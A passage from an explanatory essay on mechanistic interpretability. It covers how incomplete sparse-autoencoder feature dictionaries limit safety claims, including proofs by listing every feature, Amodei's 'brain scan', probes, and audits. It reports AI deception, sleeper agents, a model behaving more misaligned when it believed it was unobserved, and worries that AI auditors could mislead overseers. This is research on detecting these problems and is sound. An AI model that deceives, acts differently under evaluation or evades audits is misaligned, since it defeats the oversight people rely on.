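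The most detailed reply so far tests only the sparsity result. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons 23 open models need at each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. Larger models need more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000 while the share falls from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. The 92.2 per cent figure leaves out a block of neurons that is always on in the model Goodfire tested. With that block included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, instead of 7.8 per cent. The same writers are working on a test of the 90 per cent claim.

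### Where rare concepts would be

Reading an MLP's neurons directly removes one kind of dark matter, reconstruction error, because a full list of their activations is exact. It is much less clear whether this also reveals the missing features.

The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million MLP neurons, according to inneratom-ai. Olah's estimate for Claude 3 Sonnet implies at least 1.3 billion features. The models are different, but a thousandfold gap means most specific things could not each have their own neuron. Cammarata answers that a network with less room has coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general. A particular coffee shop would then be represented by a combination of broader neurons. This possibility is also the main reason to doubt Olah's estimate. Shone and Dunlap found something similar for facts. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons,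 but those neurons generally represent related concepts. If that holds widely, many of Olah's missing features may not exist as separate things, and researchers would need to learn which combinations matter.

Even if MLP neurons have no superposition, other parts of the network may. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, the running activation that each layer reads from and adds to. Gao and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream, and Engels and colleagues also studied it. Finding no superposition in MLP neurons would therefore not show that it was absent from the activations in these studies.

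The tests of neurons can also miss failures on rare concepts, because averages hide them, as they do with reconstruction error. Setting weak activations to zero could make the loss ten times as high on a concept that appears once in a million tokens, but raise the average loss by only about 0.001 per cent. It wouldn't remove a concept that activates a neuron strongly, but the neuron's description might still leave that concept out. The appendix to the Goodfire study describes a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes. If 1 per cent of such a neuron's activations were about tornadoes, a description that mentioned only Colorado would still be right about the other 99 per cent. Tigges and colleagues say that their descriptions are most precise where neurons are most active, and that some neurons really do have unrelated functions.

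Interpretability researchers originally hoped to catch these cases. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a response to the two Goodfire pieces, cites a 2021 Anthropic paper that justified the field by the "unexpected and sometimes harmful behaviors" of large models. Cammarata's 2 to 4 per cent is a share of neuron poles. It does not measure how often a rare, unexpected behaviour would involve one of those poles, or a rare mode of a neuron that he counts as understood.

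## What incomplete features mean for claims that a model is safe

Researchers and AI companies make three claims about interpretability as a safety tool. The strongest is that it can prove a model lacks some dangerous property, such as a tendency to deceive. The second is that it can reliably detect such a property, and the weakest is that it can add useful evidence to other tests. Missing features rule out the proof and make reliability very hard to establish, but they weaken the third claim much less.

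### Proof by listing every feature

The hope of proving a model safe goes back to Olah's own team. Machine learning usually deals with average performance, but a claim like "a model will never lie" covers every input, including inputs unlike anything in training. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) suggested that a complete set of features might let researchers support such claims, because they could go through the list and in some sense cover everything the model does. Olah called the idea "vague, highly speculative" and thought it had a significant chance of failing.

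The idea later got the name "enumerative safety". *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) traces it to Anthropic's 2022 work on toy models of superposition and describes a strict version, in which a model counts as unsafe if even one of its features is harmful or has unknown behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests, for example, that if researchers could identify every component of a network and none related to bioweapons, they could predict that the model probably can't teach anyone to make one.

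The argument proves a model safe only if every feature has been checked. If Olah's 2024 guess was right, the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet left out about 99 per cent of the model's features. Even a dictionary with 99.99 per cent of a billion features would lack 100,000 of them, and a dangerous feature could be among those.

Even a complete list of features would not be enough to show that a model is safe. A model that can follow a crime novel has to represent deception, so finding a deception feature does not show that the model deceives. Olah's team recognized this in 2022 and suggested a subtler claim, that no deception feature takes part in certain computations. Establishing that would also require explaining the computation that is still unexplained, including whatever the error nodes now stand in for. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* raises a more basic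 doubt, arguing that the plan relies on a strong version of the idea that networks are made of features, and that this version is probably untrue.

Experience with tiny networks is also discouraging. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes research on networks that learned group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. A 2023 paper explained the algorithm these networks use, a 2024 paper argued that the explanation was incomplete and offered another, and a 2025 paper showed that both were incomplete. Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the 2023 paper, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that he thinks he believes the 2025 paper but isn't entirely sure.

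A mathematical proof about a large model's behaviour is even further off. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, researchers have proved limits on the accuracy of a one-layer model on an artificial task, but only with great difficulty.

### How much a clean result is worth

Auditors don't need a complete list of features to detect a possible problem. Olah said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that his team had found a feature that responds to lying and deception, and that Claude starts lying when they force that feature to be active. If auditors saw it active while Claude answered a routine question about its own work, they would have good reason to investigate, but not proof, because the feature might be responding to something deceptive in the text. Seeing no such activity would be reassuring only if their dictionary of features was likely to contain the one that mattered.

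An illustrative calculation shows how much this matters. Let p be the chance, before any test, that a model has a hidden problem, and let c be the catch rate, the share of such problems that the tool finds. Assume that the tool never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the model still has a problem is:

p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

Suppose p, the chance of a problem before the audit, is 10 per cent. If the tool catches 60 per cent of such problems, the chance after a clean result is 4.3 per cent. If it catches 95 per cent, the chance falls to 0.6 per cent. If it catches none, the chance stays at 10 per cent, even if the audit looked thorough.

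Nobody can measure the catch rate, c, against features that nobody has found. Auditors can plant problems in test models and count how many they catch. If they caught 20 out of 20, they could be fairly confident of a catch rate above 86 per cent for problems of that sort. But somebody had to think of each planted problem, and a real one might depend on features outside the dictionary. Suppose the auditors think the relevant features are equally likely to be in the dictionary or missing from it, and that the catch rate is 95 per cent if they are present and zero if they are missing. A clean result then leaves a 5.5 per cent chance of a problem, which is higher than the chance left by a tool known to catch 60 per cent of problems.

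Barez and colleagues make a similar point with a hypothetical audit that finds no deception circuit after examining 30 per cent of a model's computation. The circuit could be in the other 70 per cent. They add that auditors can overlook features they have already extracted. In their example, a safety team checks the 1,000 features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour and misses others that also contribute to deception but have harmless descriptions.

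### Amodei's "brain scan"

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it to correct the problems they found, and scan it again. He expects these scans to become a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models.

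This is mostly a claim about the catch rate, and Amodei does not promise a proof. He comes closer to promising one when he writes that looking inside models might let developers "systematically block all jailbreaks" (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Blocking all of them seems to require the same completeness as enumerative safety.

According to the essay, Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei bet strongly that it would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he worried that interpretability might not be ready in time.

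Amodei writes that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but acknowledges that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Anthropic would then have found about 3 per cent of them. His 30 million seems to include the dead latents in the largest dictionary. If only the roughly 12 million live ones are counted, the share is closer to 1 per cent.

A scan that misses most features could still find most problems, if the problems that matter involve common features. A model that lies in many ordinary conversations probably uses features that are active often enough for a dictionary to include them. The scan would be most likely to miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. Repeated scanning and retraining could make a clean result less informative, because retraining would remove the problems the scan can find and leave the others.

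In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei is more careful about what interpretability offers. He writes that looking inside a model makes it possible "in principle" to deduce what it would do in a situation that nobody can test directly. He compares this to opening a watch that still keeps time and finding a part that is about to fail. The comparison works only if the inspector can see the failing part. He presents interpretability as one of several safeguards, alongside better training, monitoring of models in use, and legislation.

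### Partial understanding as one safeguard among several

Nanda once hoped that researchers would fully reverse-engineer AI models. By 2025 he had given up that hope, and he told Wiblin that nobody should expect interpretability or any other field of safety research to provide confidence that a model isn't deceptive. He still thinks that "mediumly reliably finding deceptive AI is incredibly helpful". Wiblin's summary of the interview suggests that identifying 90 per cent of the concepts a model uses, 90 per cent of the time, would be a real help if developers combined it with other methods.

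Nanda's comparison with other methods is persuasive, because testers can't try every input either, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized some of Anthropic's pre-release tests as tests. Anthropic's interpretability team then altered a test model's internal state so that it believed nobody was evaluating it, and it behaved in a more misaligned way (further from what its developers intended). Behavioural tests alone would have made the model look better aligned than it was, and the team learned this without a nearly complete list of features.

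Combining methods can help a lot, but only if they miss different problems. Suppose the auditors in the illustrative case above add a behavioural test that also catches 60 per cent of problems. If the two methods miss problems independently, together they miss only 16 per cent, and two clean results leave a 1.7 per cent chance of a problem. If they miss exactly the same problems, the chance stays at 4.3 per cent. Some overlap is likely, because a behaviour with a very rare trigger may never come up in testing, and the features behind it may be too rare for a dictionary to learn.

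### How SAEs did on practical tasks

In March 2025 Nanda's team at DeepMind reported disappointing results for SAEs on practical tasks and made them a lower priority. At detecting harmful requests, SAEs did worse than linear probes, a simpler method in which researchers use labelled examples to find a single direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Wiblin reports that probes identified harmful requests with 99.9 per cent accuracy, even when a jailbreak had got past the model's usual refusal. Probes are also cheap enough to run on every request, whereas monitoring with another language model might cost a hundred times as much. By contrast, Nanda's team had used 20 petabytes of storage to produce its SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models.

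One likely reason is that a probe uses the whole activation, including the reconstruction error that an SAE leaves out. Another is feature absorption. An SAE can learn a latent for "starts with E, but isn't the word elephant" and let the elephant latent cover the exception, so that fewer latents are active. Nanda thinks researchers can fix this with effort. Until they do, a clean result is weaker evidence even for features that seem to be in the dictionary, because a latent for deception might stay inactive on one kind of deception.

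The results are evidence against using SAEs to detect known problems, but probes do not solve the problem of missing features. A probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already know what to look for. In the discussion that followed, one researcher compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which are useful for a first look at unfamiliar data but usually do worse than a purpose-built method once there is a specific hypothesis to test.

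Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, replied that people who had seen SAEs as a step towards enumerative safety probably did need to change their minds a good deal, but that he had not been relying on that. He argued that if interpretability will ever be useful, then vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. He guessed that only about 35 per cent of its expected value lies in discovering problems nobody anticipated. He saw more value in cases where researchers know about a problem but lack the data to isolate it, such as the profession classifier that relied on gender. He acknowledged that simply deleting words also worked well on that task, which made him less confident that his approach would succeed on harder ones.

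There is good evidence that interpretability can find some hidden behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to behave deceptively in ways that standard tests miss. In a follow-up study, researchers detected the deceptive behaviour from the models' activations alone, though in this case the researchers knew what they had planted.

### Audits of whole models

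In 2025, Anthropic ran an exercise that came closer to a realistic test. According to Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a "red team" deliberately gave a model an alignment problem, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several "blue teams" tried to work out what was wrong. Multiple blue teams succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. Wiblin gives the tools more credit. His summary says that Marks ran the competitions and that the teams with SAEs won.

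It is unclear from Amodei's more cautious wording how much the tools mattered, since the teams could also use other methods. The exercise shows that auditors can find a hidden objective without a full account of a model's features, but one planted problem is far too small a sample to estimate how often auditors would catch such problems. If the blue teams knew from the start that something was wrong, they also had an advantage over most auditors, because they could keep looking until they found it. Auditors of a new commercial model have to decide when to stop without knowing whether there is anything to find.

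Anthropic now uses interpretability to audit new models before releasing them. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that Anthropic looks for evidence of deception, scheming, power-seeking, and a tendency to behave differently under evaluation. With each release, Anthropic also publishes a system card, a report on the model's behaviour and risks. Amodei says these cards "aim for completeness". An interpretability audit can't be complete in the sense that enumerative safety requires while most of the model's features may still be unidentified. Auditors can look for a list of known warning signs and report which ones they found.

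### Using AI to audit AI

A person would need about 1,900 years to spend one minute on each of a billion features without a break, which makes handing the work to AI attractive. Anthropic already has Claude label features, though Olah said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the labels are often true in a sense but too general to capture what is specific about the feature.

He was also "a little suspicious" of the whole approach, partly because he wants humans to understand neural networks. He compared himself to mathematicians who don't count a computer's proof. His other reason was safety. He cited a famous talk about compilers, the programs that turn source code into software. A compiler containing malicious code could insert that code into the next compiler, and nobody reading the source code would see it. Similarly, an unsafe AI system might mislead the people who use it to check other systems.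 Olah did not think this was a big concern in 2024, but he wondered whether people could trust very powerful AI systems as auditors. He added that he might just be rationalizing his preference.

Olah had made a related argument in *Interpretability Dreams*. He thought there were probably ways around the problem of trust, but that many of them would make interpretability fail in the same cases as other approaches to safety. That would remove much of the benefit of combining methods. He accepted that interpretability might need AI anyway, and suggested a compromise in which AI speeds up the work and humans verify the important parts.

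Barez and colleagues are more hopeful. They think it would be difficult for a model to hide deception from a sufficiently capable AI auditor with a varied set of tools. But they cite research in which current interpretability tools gave AI auditors no clear advantage over questioning the model and studying its answers.

### What policymakers hear

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, worried in 2024 that results from SAEs were misleading policymakers. He cited the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which told policymakers that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes. If officials believed that, they might see less need for safety rules.

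Other researchers replied that this was unfair to Anthropic. One pointed out that Olah had just told the New York Times that many challenges lay ahead, even though the one that had seemed scariest no longer looked like a roadblock. Another said that the venture capitalists were lying to governments and had not been misled by Anthropic's publicity. Casper accepted that these points were basically fair and that Olah's team had been clear about how much work remained. But he thought the misconception had to come from somewhere, and that claims such as "sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" probably contributed. He considered it at least somewhat reasonable to ask researchers to write so that others could not easily misuse their statements.

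The critics are right that the papers themselves include caveats. Templeton and colleagues wrote that their work on Claude 3 Sonnet "does not show that any features are *actually* useful for safety", and warned that the mere existence of features for deception or power-seeking should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. But a caveat inside a long technical paper does little to inform an official who hears only that researchers can now read a model's mind.

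Barez and colleagues propose that safety claims state their coverage. An auditor would report finding no deception circuit among the connections with the top 10 per cent of scores for influence on the output, rather than claim that the model has none, and would name the tools used and their limitations. For a dictionary, though, the most important coverage figure is the share of the model's features that it contains, and nobody can state that yet because nobody knows the total number of features.
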